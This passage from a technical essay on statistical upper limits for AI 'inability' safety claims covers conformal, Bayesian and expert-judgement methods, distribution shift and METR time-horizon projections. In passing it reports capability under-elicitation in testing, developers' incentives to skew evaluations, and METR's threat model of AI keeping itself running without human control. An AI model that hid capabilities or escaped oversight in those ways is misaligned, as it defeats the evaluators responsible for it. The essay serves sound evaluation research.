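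With six points, their general guarantee is uninformative, because it allows average coverage to fall short by at least 7, and a shortfall of 1 would already mean covering nothing. The method also keeps the standard adjustment for sample size, so a 95% limit from six points uses the residual at which the cumulative weight reaches 7 × 0.95/6 = 1.108. The weights add up to 1, so the limit is infinite however the evaluator distributes them.

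Weighted methods address a separate problem, in which new models' cheap scores follow a different distribution from the anchors', and they don't supply the missing observations either. To get a finite 95% limit from six anchors, an evaluator has to assume something about outcomes more extreme than any observed. For example, if other evidence established that no model could be more than 10 points above the line fixed in advance, the invented model's outcome could not exceed 34. This claim would hold without any calibration points, but its strength would depend entirely on the evidence for the 10-point maximum.

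## The case for priors and expert judgement when anchors are few

Conformal prediction gives no finite 95% limit from six anchors because it assumes nothing about outcomes beyond the largest residual. A Bayesian analysis can add the missing assumption explicitly as a prior, the probability distribution the evaluator assigns to the unknown quantities before seeing the anchors. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the anchors to give a posterior, the updated distribution. Other researchers doubt that any calculated limit is enough to support an inability claim, and they leave more of the decision to expert judgement. Both approaches use information from outside the anchors, but only the Bayesian analysis requires expressing it numerically.

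### A vague prior gives the prediction limit

The unknowns in the worked example are the intercept, the slope and the true scatter σ. A standard vague prior spreads belief evenly over the intercept, the slope and the logarithm of σ. If the evaluator knew σ, the new model's outcome would have a normal distribution with a mean of 24 and a variance of σ² × (1 + h). Since they don't, they average over the posterior for σ, in which 66/σ² has a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. This gives a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, centred on 24, with a 95th percentile of 33.4.

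This is exactly the prediction limit, but it has a different meaning. Given the prior and the normal model, there is a 95% probability that this AI model's outcome would be below 33.4, and a 2.65% probability that it would be above the harm threshold of 36. Decision-makers usually want probabilities like these, which the ordinary prediction limit does not provide.

### How much the prior matters

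An informative prior can lower the limit, but with six anchors even perfect knowledge of the scatter would lower it only from 33.4 to 31.3.

Such knowledge helps far more with three anchors, which leave only one degree of freedom. At their average score, the limit with a vague prior is 7.29 residual standard deviations above the line (6.314 × √(4/3)). If σ is known, the limit is 1.90σ above the line (1.645 × √(4/3)). If the three scores average 50 and the line and residual standard deviation are the same as before, the limit at that average is 53.6 with the vague prior and 31.7 with σ known, so whether the model passes depends entirely on the prior.

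The vague prior is hard to defend here because it leaves a probability of about 6.5% that the scatter is above 50, and percentages between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation that large. But an evaluator who replaces it has to say how large the scatter probably is, and the result depends heavily on that judgement. The table shows the effect of priors with the weight of four degrees of freedom, which is as much information about the scatter as the six anchors provide.

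| Prior belief about the scatter | 95% limit, six anchors | 95% limit, three anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 33.4 | 53.6 |
| About 2 | 30.5 | 29.9 |
| About 4.06 | 32.2 | 33.5 |
| About 8 | 36.8 | 41.2 |
| Exactly 4.06 | 31.3 | 31.7 |

These limits come from averaging the prior and residual variances, weighted by their degrees of freedom, and using the t value for their combined degrees of freedom. The invented model passes with six anchors if the prior scatter is no more than about 7.35, but with three anchors the prior scatter must be no more than 5.4. An evaluator who expects a scatter of 2 gets a lower limit from three anchors than from six, because three anchors provide less evidence against that expectation.

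A developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a small prior scatter, and three anchors would rarely be enough to show that it was too small. If the developer reports the prior at which the conclusion changes, as in the figures of 7.35 and 5.4, a reviewer can judge whether a scatter that large is plausible.

### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Conservative Bayesian inference removes some of this freedom. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Researchers at City, University of London, including Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, developed the method for safety-critical software.

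One motivation was the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. At one stage, people seemed to argue that being reasonably confident in the stricter figure allowed them to treat the weaker one as certain.

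Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when this reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x that the failure probability is below y, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure on a random demand is then at most

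(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

For the sum to be one in 1,000 when y is one in 10,000, x can be no more than 0.0009, so the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure. The doubt, x, is added in full, so making y smaller cannot compensate for it.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented model, whose 2.65% probability of exceeding the threshold assumes a straight line, normal errors and a new model that resembles the anchors. If the evaluator puts a 5% chance on any of these assumptions being wrong, and counts the model as exceeding the threshold in every such case, the probability rises to about 7.5%. To keep it at 5%, they would need to be 97.6% confident in the assumptions. Six anchors cannot provide that confidence, so it has to come from judgement.

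The method's worst-case estimate falls sharply once a system has operated without failure. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 90% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in 2,000 demands (0.05%). Before any tests, the worst-case failure probability is 10%. After 50 demands without a failure it is 0.13%, and after 1,000 it is 0.054%. It never falls below 0.05%, because the expert expressed no belief about lower values. For an inability claim, the closest equivalent to these tests would be a record of earlier limits that later studies had confirmed.

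### A worked example with self-driving cars

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. It asked how many miles a car must drive without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The human rate, p, is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The developers aim for a rate, ε, a hundred times lower, and before road testing the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this target.

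The worst-case prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the remaining 10% just above p. A car in the second position is unsafe, but only barely, so a clean driving record is weak evidence against it. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and n miles without a fatality multiply them by approximately e^(n(p − ε)). For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles.

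A classical calculation with no prior requires 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident that the developers met their goal, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million. The requirements under the two priors therefore differ almost sevenfold, even though the calculation takes the worst case under each. The method guards against unintended assumptions, but it cannot correct a stated belief that is too optimistic.

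Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens after an update, which resembles the release of a new AI model. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor's 90% confidence in the developers' goal applied only to the old version.

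Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most conservative, or worst-case, prior depends on the observations, the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the exact claim. A prior that is the worst case for one claim can be too optimistic for another. An AI evaluator who had found the worst case for the average model would have to work it out again for a single new model. Salako and Muhammad also note that small departures from the assumption of independent failures can change the results considerably.

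### The objection to numerical thresholds

Goemans and colleagues stated their cyber threshold in words, and they argue that connecting test results to a numerical threshold would "suggest a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". They concede that a verbal threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They also regard the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that has to take a model's benefits into account, and no analysis of anchors can settle that judgement.

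Their objection concerns risk in the world, whereas the threshold of 36 in the worked example is a study result. An evaluator can check whether a study's result is above 36, but it is much harder to show that 36% of novices finishing a laboratory task corresponds to an unacceptable chance of an attack. Even if a prediction limit is sound for the study's outcome, linking that outcome to the harm still takes judgement.

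Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify such judgements. They expanded a small part of the safety case by Goemans and colleagues and calculated the confidence it could support. This part concerns whether a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It has seven components, including the evidence for each step and the assumptions that connect the steps.

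If the seven components are independent and all of them must hold, their probabilities multiply. An overall confidence of 95% then requires a probability p of about 99.3% for each component, since p⁷ = 0.95. A more cautious method, which adds the components' probabilities of failure, gives nearly the same figure. With lower probabilities, chosen for illustration, the first method gave an overall confidence of about 20% and the second gave zero. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would struggle to reach 99.3% for any component that depends on future behaviour, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. A full safety case has many more than seven components.

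A statistical limit has this problem too, because it supports only one step of an inability argument. A limit that is wrong 5% of the time uses up the entire allowance for doubt, leaving none for the threat model, the choice of study or the quality of the testing. If the invented model needed a 99.3% prediction limit, the limit would be about 42 and the model would fail.

The calculation may be too pessimistic. Barrett and colleagues point out that the components are probably related, and that independent lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence. Their method also penalises thoroughness, because every extra component with any doubt lowers the total. They still found the attempt useful because it revealed weak points in the argument. Practitioners are more sceptical. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative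 opinion of numerical confidence methods, and only one had a positive opinion.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outside reviewers whose explicit job is to find flaws. A developer's own staff have a motive to conclude that the model is safe, and might unintentionally choose tests that miss a dangerous ability. A hostile reviewer might notice an attack route that nobody had thought to test, which no multiple of the residual standard deviation allows for.

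### Whether tests can set an upper bound at all

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a more basic objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to train a system on the proxy tasks before counting a failure as evidence, but Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's full capability. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of software flaw) in one benchmark. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

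*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats the point as widely accepted. It also describes a kind of failure that better testing cannot remove. A system that cannot tell two inputs apart must respond to both in the same way, so it fails whenever they require different responses. Such limits are of little help with an inability claim about biology, where the question is how much a model's answers help a person.

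Underestimating the score on the cheap test would change the result in the worked example. If better prompting raised the invented model's score from 50 to 60, the prediction would rise from 24 to 30 and the prediction limit from 33.4 to 39.9. The limits allow for this error only if evaluators tested every anchor equally badly, because the fitted line would then already reflect the shortfall. The danger is that evaluators get less out of the new model than they got out of the anchors.

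Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of human misuse, because evaluators only need to find the abilities that attackers could find. Evaluators must be better at finding them than attackers are, for example because they can retrain the model and attackers can't. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart's objection therefore does not rule out a claim about what novices can do with a model that stays under the developer's control. But any upper limit for such a claim depends on an assumption about the quality of the testing, and evaluators cannot verify that assumption from the anchors.

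### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

A developer who cannot exclude a capability can drop the inability claim and apply safeguards. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did this in August 2025 when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could do this and described the decision as precautionary. It had given the same reason when it launched ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that carries out tasks for its users.

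OpenAI was still reasoning this way about cybersecurity in 2026. After tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the level above the High rating it had given earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model did meet the Critical threshold, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

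Like a non-inferiority trial, precautionary classification puts the burden of proof on the party claiming that there is no unacceptable harm. It also does not require a precise estimate from very few studies. The main drawback is that safeguards may restrict legitimate users of a harmless model. The safety argument also then depends on the safeguards working, rather than on the model being unable to cause unacceptable harm.

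The phrase "cannot rule out" still doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to rule a capability out. Two developers with the same six anchors could both follow a precautionary policy and reach different decisions. A developer who required the prediction limit, 33.4, to be below 36 would release the invented model without safeguards, while one who required the 95/95 limit, 41.0, to be below 36 would not.

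### Testing expert judgement against known answers

Expert judgement can be checked by comparing experts' numerical forecasts with measured outcomes. In the Active Site trial, the forecast success rate for novices with AI models was about five times the actual rate. The error was in the cautious direction, but a single trial cannot show whether experts usually err that way.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) made many more checks, but used language models in place of human experts. In the Delphi method, experts make independent estimates and explain them, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. A typical study takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz instructed the models to answer as, for example, a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

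They tested these panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for AI agents. They hid each of 73 results in turn and gave a panel of five the remaining results, with descriptions of the agents and usually of the tasks. Each panellist gave a best estimate and a plausible range in a single round, without discussion.

The best estimates from panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other results. The panels' ranges were much less reliable, and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. An inability claim depends on the upper end of a range, so a panel with accurate best estimates could still give false reassurance. On one benchmark, the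 largest errors came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen, as a new AI model often does.

This is weak evidence about human experts. The panellists were language models, and different roles given to the same model are less independent than different people. The test left out the discussion and revision that are central to the Delphi method. Nobody told the panellists what probability their ranges should have, so there is no target to compare with the 39% to 80%. The hidden values were benchmark scores, and predicting one benchmark score from others is probably easier than predicting what people can do with a model's help.

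Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts, but on questions without known answers. In one study they reproduced, by Murray and colleagues, two groups of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely someone was to develop malware successfully with help from AI models of different abilities. In effect, the experts drew the fitted relation by judgement, using benchmark tasks as the cheap score. The two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so at least one group must have been wrong by an average of 8.3 points or more, about twice the residual standard deviation of the six invented anchors.

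Agreement within a panel is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In another comparison, the panellists estimated the average ransom paid by victims who pay. Four of the five Claude panellists misread the question and gave figures far too low, starting from a baseline of about $165,000 instead of $550,000. The fifth read it correctly and answered $575,000, but cut the estimate to $275,000 after seeing the others' answers. Barrett and colleagues also used a panel of language models to estimate how likely various objections to the cyber safety case were to succeed. Ten runs gave similar figures, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that its estimates are accurate.

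A statistician can reply that these weaknesses are visible only because the panels gave numbers. When Bishop and colleagues looked back at Sizewell B, they could not clearly determine how confident the assessor had been in the accepted failure rate, or how confident the regulator had needed to be. Without those figures, nobody could later tell whether the assessor had been too confident.

A panel that judges the invented model to be "of no concern" has the same problem. If a later study gave an outcome of 37, the panel could say it had expected roughly that, while an evaluator who had published a 95% limit of 33.4 would have to admit that the limit had failed. One failure would prove little, but if five of twenty such limits failed, that would be strong evidence that they were too low. Advocates of expert judgement can fairly answer that studies are so few and expensive that a record of twenty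 could take many years to build. Meanwhile, experts can state the probability they assign to an outcome above 36, and the first study to test it will begin that record.

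## Whether a new model behaves like the anchor models

The limits of 27.7, 33.4 and 41.0 all come from the distances between six anchor models and a line. They apply to a new model only if it departs from the line as the anchors did. Experts who judge a new model by its predecessors also rely on it resembling them, but they can adjust for differences they notice.

### What each limit requires

A confidence limit requires the new model to belong to the group whose average the line describes. To bound that one model's outcome, it also requires the model's true outcome to lie on the true line. A prediction limit and a Bayesian limit with a vague prior both require the new model's distance from the true line to be an independent draw from the same normal distribution as the anchors' distances. A tolerance limit requires this of every later model the developer applies it to, perhaps for years.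 Conformal prediction does not require a normal distribution, but the new model still has to be exchangeable with the anchors.

Suppose a new training method makes models more helpful than their benchmark scores indicate, so that their outcomes average 4.06 points (one standard deviation of the scatter) higher than those of anchor models with the same scores. The table shows how often each limit would still exceed the outcome of a new model that scores 50, if the errors are otherwise normal with the same spread.

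| Limit | Coverage if the model resembles the anchors | Coverage if such models lie 4.06 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence limit | 77% | 45% |
| Conformal limit, largest of six residuals from a line fixed in advance | 86% | 59% |
| 95% prediction limit | 95% | 81% |
| 95/95 tolerance limit | 99% | 96% |

The tolerance limit does best because it starts so far above the line. A cautious evaluator might prefer it for that reason, but its formula does not account for a shift, and a shift of 10 points would reduce its coverage to about 79%. Evaluators cannot estimate the size of the shift from the anchors, because developers trained all the anchors before the new method existed.

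### How the resemblance breaks down

Newer models tend to score higher than older ones. If the six anchors came out in the order A to F, each scored higher than the one before. Exchangeable models would come out in that order with probability 1/720 (6! = 720), so the pairs of scores and outcomes are not exchangeable. This undermines full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, whose guarantees require exchangeable pairs. Split conformal prediction requires only exchangeable residuals, and the normal formulas treat the scores as fixed. Both can still hold when scores rise over time, if the residuals don't change with time.

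An evaluator can test whether new models behave like the anchors by predicting each anchor from those released before it. For anchor D, the line fitted to A, B and C gives a 95% prediction limit of 53.2, and D's outcome was 20. For E, the limit is 38.0 and the outcome was 26. For F, the test is the same as the earlier leave-one-out check, in which its outcome exceeded the limit. One miss in three is weak evidence, but F is the latest model, and a developer would want to know why it missed before relying on the line for the next model.

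New training methods can change the outcome without changing the score. A model that learns to ask a confused beginner the right questions might help novices far more without scoring higher on a multiple-choice benchmark. The opposite also happens, when training on questions like those in the benchmark raises the score but not the outcome. The second case is less dangerous because the inflated score makes an inability claim harder to support.

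The fitted relation also does not apply to a new model if the anchors' scores came from a full set of tests and the new model's came from a selection. Developers usually publish benchmarks on which a model does well, which inflates its benchmark score and its predicted outcome. A developer who wants to make an inability claim has the opposite incentive and could report the tests on which the model scores lowest.

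### Weighting the anchors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to one kind of change. In a covariate shift, the new cases have a different distribution of scores, but cases with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes as before. Their method gives each anchor a weight, w, equal to how much more common its score is among new models than in the population the anchors came from. Each anchor's share is then

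share of anchor i = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(x₆) + w(x₀)],

where x₀ is the new model's score. The new model has a share too, w(x₀) divided by the same total. Its residual is unknown and could be arbitrarily large, so the method places this share at infinity. The evaluator sorts the residuals from lowest to highest, adds up the shares until they reach the desired level, and adds the residual at that point to the prediction. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/7 and the result is the ordinary conformal limit.

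Suppose instead that scores above 45 are now three times as common, relative to lower scores, as when the anchors came out. Anchors A, B and C then have a weight of 1 each, while D, E, F and the new model have a weight of 3 each. The total is 15, so the new model's share is 3/15, or 20%. With the line fixed in advance, the limit is still 29, but its level drops from 85.7% to 80%. At any level above 80%, the limit is infinite.

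The method works much less well for a model that outscores all its predecessors. If its score is 20 times as common among new models as it used to be, and each of the six anchors has a weight of 1, the new model has 20/26, or 77%, of the total weight. No finite limit is then possible above the 23% level. In general, a finite 95% limit requires the anchors' weights to add up to at least 19 times the new model's weight. A heavy weight on the new model means the old population contained few models like it, so the anchors provide little evidence about its residual. If the old population had no models with such a score, the weight is undefined and the method does not apply.

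The method works well with enough data. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, repeatedly drawing test sets in which some kinds of measurement were over-represented. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the test measurements on average, and weighting raised this to 90.8%. Weighting also made coverage vary more from one trial to the next, because the heavily weighted points have most of the influence and the effective sample size falls. They calculate this size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. For the six anchors with weights of 1 and 3, the result is 144/30, or 4.8.

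Large weights especially weaken guarantees that must hold for one particular set of anchors. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where one rare group is about 21 times as common among new cases as among calibration cases. Any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is then only as strong as it would be with a calibration set about 21 times smaller, which would reduce six anchors to less than a third of one.

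AI evaluators could estimate the weights fairly easily, because this takes only cheap scores. The assumption that a score of 50 means the same for a new model as for an old one is a harder problem. Weighting corrects for new models scoring higher, but not for new models helping novices more than old models with the same score. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version for label shift, in which the distribution of outcomes changes but the distribution of scores among models with a given outcome stays the same. Its weights depend on how common each outcome is among new models, which evaluators could learn only from the expensive studies.

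### A bound on the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow for changes of any kind, including in the relation between score and outcome. The evaluator fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each anchor beforehand, giving more to those that probably resemble the new model. The new model always has a weight of 1, and the shares follow as before. Coverage is then at least

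(1 − α) − sum over the anchors of (share × distance),

where α is the intended error rate. The distance measures how much the distribution of the residuals would change if the anchor and the new model swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. For independent models, it is at most twice the distance between the anchor's own residual distribution and the new model's.

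Suppose there are six equally weighted anchors, and the new model's residual distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from each of theirs. Coverage can then fall by at most 2 × 0.1 × 6/7, or 17 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee from 85.7% to 68.6%. With normal errors and a scatter of 4.06, a new model that lies on average just 1 point higher is enough to produce that distance. True coverage in that case would be about 80%; the guarantee is lower because it has to hold for every possible change of that size.

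Giving older anchors less weight reduces the possible loss of coverage but increases the new model's share of the weight, which is placed at infinity. If the latest anchor has a weight of 0.8 and each earlier anchor has 0.8 times the weight of the one after it, the six weights add up to 2.95. The new model has a weight of 1, so its share is 1/3.95, or 25%, and the limit is infinite at any level above 75%. Giving every anchor a weight of zero loses no coverage but makes the limit infinite at every level.

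The bound on lost coverage is least useful when the new model differs most from the anchors, which is also when evaluators most need it. Suppose that training methods changed completely just before the last two anchors. With the weights above, the four older anchors have a combined share of 38%, so coverage could fall by up to 38 percentage points. If the new model is the first one trained with the new method, every anchor is out of date and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions when the new case is nothing like the old ones.

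Their experiments tested weighting with plentiful data. In simulations with 2,000 points and two abrupt changes in the relation, ordinary conformal intervals covered 83.5% of cases instead of the intended 90%. Weighting the residuals raised coverage to 88.4%, and also fitting the line with more weight on recent points raised it to 90.6%. On 3,444 records of Australian electricity use, the ordinary method covered 85.2%. When the researchers shuffled the records into random order, it covered 89.9%, so the change over time had caused the loss. The weighted methods gave each point 0.99 times the weight of the next, so the share at infinity was only about 1% once the series was long.

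Selection can make prediction intervals as unreliable as change over time can. Barber and colleagues also predicted changes in the 2020 US presidential vote, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict 1,957 counties elsewhere. The ordinary intervals covered the actual change in 74.3% of the predicted counties. Anchor models are also a selected group, because researchers study the models they can access and find interesting.

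### Predicting time horizons from capability indices

No public series of harm studies is long enough to test these assumptions. The nearest substitute is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a measurement uses more than a hundred software tasks and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Forecasters therefore try to predict the horizon from an index that combines published benchmark scores. The index serves as the easily obtained score and the horizon as the outcome that takes more work to measure, although the horizon measures ability rather than harm.

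In February 2026, a forecaster fitted the logarithm of the horizon to such an index for eight models and predicted the horizons of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus came out far ahead, largely because of a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding them lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of a coding benchmark, which moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus even though neither model's own scores had changed. The forecaster suspected that the two models' developers had published favourable benchmarks, and expected both models to do worse than predicted.

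Adding a new model to an index of this kind can change the scores of all the other models. An evaluator using such an index for an inability claim would have to fix the benchmarks and their difficulties before testing the new model.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, uses Anthropic's internal version of a different index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's system cards have included a plot of the internal version since Claude Mythos Preview. The analysis reads the values off one of these plots and fits the logarithm of METR's horizon to them. R-squared was above 0.99 for the 50% horizon, and the line predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The predicted 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, was 5.5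 hours.

METR then measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, 44% below the prediction. This may not mean the prediction failed, because METR had tested an early version from February or March, while the index value belonged to the version launched on 7 April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same consultant, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cyber tests. Anthropic also recalculated the index with 11 evaluations instead of 25, which lowered the prediction for the launch version from 5.5 to 4.6 hours. The 50% prediction could not be checked because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

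The comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the fitted relation. The prediction also overestimated the model's capability, which is harmless for an inability claim because any upper limit above 5.5 hours would have held for the version METR tested.

A high R-squared does not make a prediction an upper limit. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the line accounts for:

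R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances of the outcomes from their mean).

R-squared for the six invented anchors is 1 − 66/696, or 0.905, yet the prediction limit is still more than 9 points above the fitted line. R-squared rises when the anchors cover a wider range, even if the residuals stay the same size, and time horizons cover a very wide range. For example, suppose eight invented models have horizons that double at each step, from 5 minutes to almost 11 hours, and index values that rise in equal steps. If R-squared is 0.99, the 95% prediction limit for a model one step further on is about 57% higher than the prediction. A prediction of 21 hours would then have a limit of about 33 hours, assuming the relation stays straight.

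The linear relation fitted to the anchor models may not hold for a new model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing a curved relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but was close to linear in the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line fitted mostly to models in the easy stretch would probably predict horizons that are too long for later models. Here that error would be on the cautious side, but a relation that bent the other way would make an upper limit too low.

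A 2025 study of scaling laws used latent variables, which are unobserved abilities inferred from benchmark results, and its 95% prediction intervals were reliable across many models. This is evidence that such intervals can work when there is data from many comparable models. It is much weaker evidence that they work for a line fitted to six anchor models and used to predict what people can do in a laboratory.

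### METR's projection for OpenAI's models

METR has also published an upper limit in advance. In November 2025, it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and asked how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR made the projection with a hierarchical bootstrap, resampling its data many times and repeating the analysis on each sample. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR projected growth from that horizon at that rate, but started the projection 60 days early in case OpenAI was already using an equally capable model internally. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the horizon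 METR had measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

This number is closer to a confidence limit than to a prediction limit. It allows for uncertainty about the trend and its starting point, but the procedure has no separate term for a later model that lies well above the trend. METR added some margin by judgement, basing its risk assessment on a ceiling of 20 hours, which it believed most ways of extrapolating would stay below.

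The ceiling depends on METR's assumption that there would be no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing power, though METR said it could not rule these out. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about these assumptions, but METR did not independently verify it. In effect, METR assumed that later models would resemble earlier ones.

METR also relied on judgement to link the ceiling to harm. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and AI that can acquire resources and keep itself running without human control. It judged that a 20-hour horizon was too low for either, because models at that level would fail half of tasks of that length and usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. METR did not state the horizon at which either danger would begin, so there is no harm threshold to compare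 with the limit.

Later figures support the assumption that benchmarks overstate what AI models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the 80% horizons forecasters derive from capability indices are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a commentator comparing different organisations' measures, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact ratios.

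### Checking the projection

METR added GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its public results in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 10 April. On 8 May, when it added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned for the first time that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. This suggests that none of the three OpenAI models had exceeded 16 hours, so the 20-hour ceiling probably held for the OpenAI models METR had tested by April. But the projection also covered models OpenAI had not released, and METR warns against treating its public results as a complete record of the most capable models.

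The lower figure of 13 hours 25 minutes is harder to check, because METR changed its tasks and statistical model between November and April, so a limit from November and a measurement from April are not quite comparable. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, explaining that the original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models on the new tasks and reports that the results generally fell within the old intervals. In March, it corrected the statistical model, which it says lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

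The measurements are also uncertain in absolute terms. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but individual time horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human completion times had a systematic error as large as the differences between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

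By November 2026, METR had moved on to longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a news report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

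Projecting that pace forward from 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 gives about 7.5 hours by the end of April 2026. Projecting it back five months from 40 hours in September gives about 15 hours for the same date. METR's limit lies between these two rough estimates, so the trend cannot show whether the limit held.

Anthropic's early Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon above 16 hours, which exceeds the limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. The projection was only for OpenAI's models, so this result does not contradict it, but the limit would have been wrong by March if applied to the whole industry. The tasks could not show whether the model had also passed 20 hours, so later results can test a limit only if it is within the range that the expensive study can measure.

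### The errors that held novices back

The Active Site trial bears most directly on an inability claim. In that trial, novices with mid-2025 models did not do significantly better than those with the internet alone. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a new analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They asked how often participants had failed because of bad advice and how often because of poor technique.

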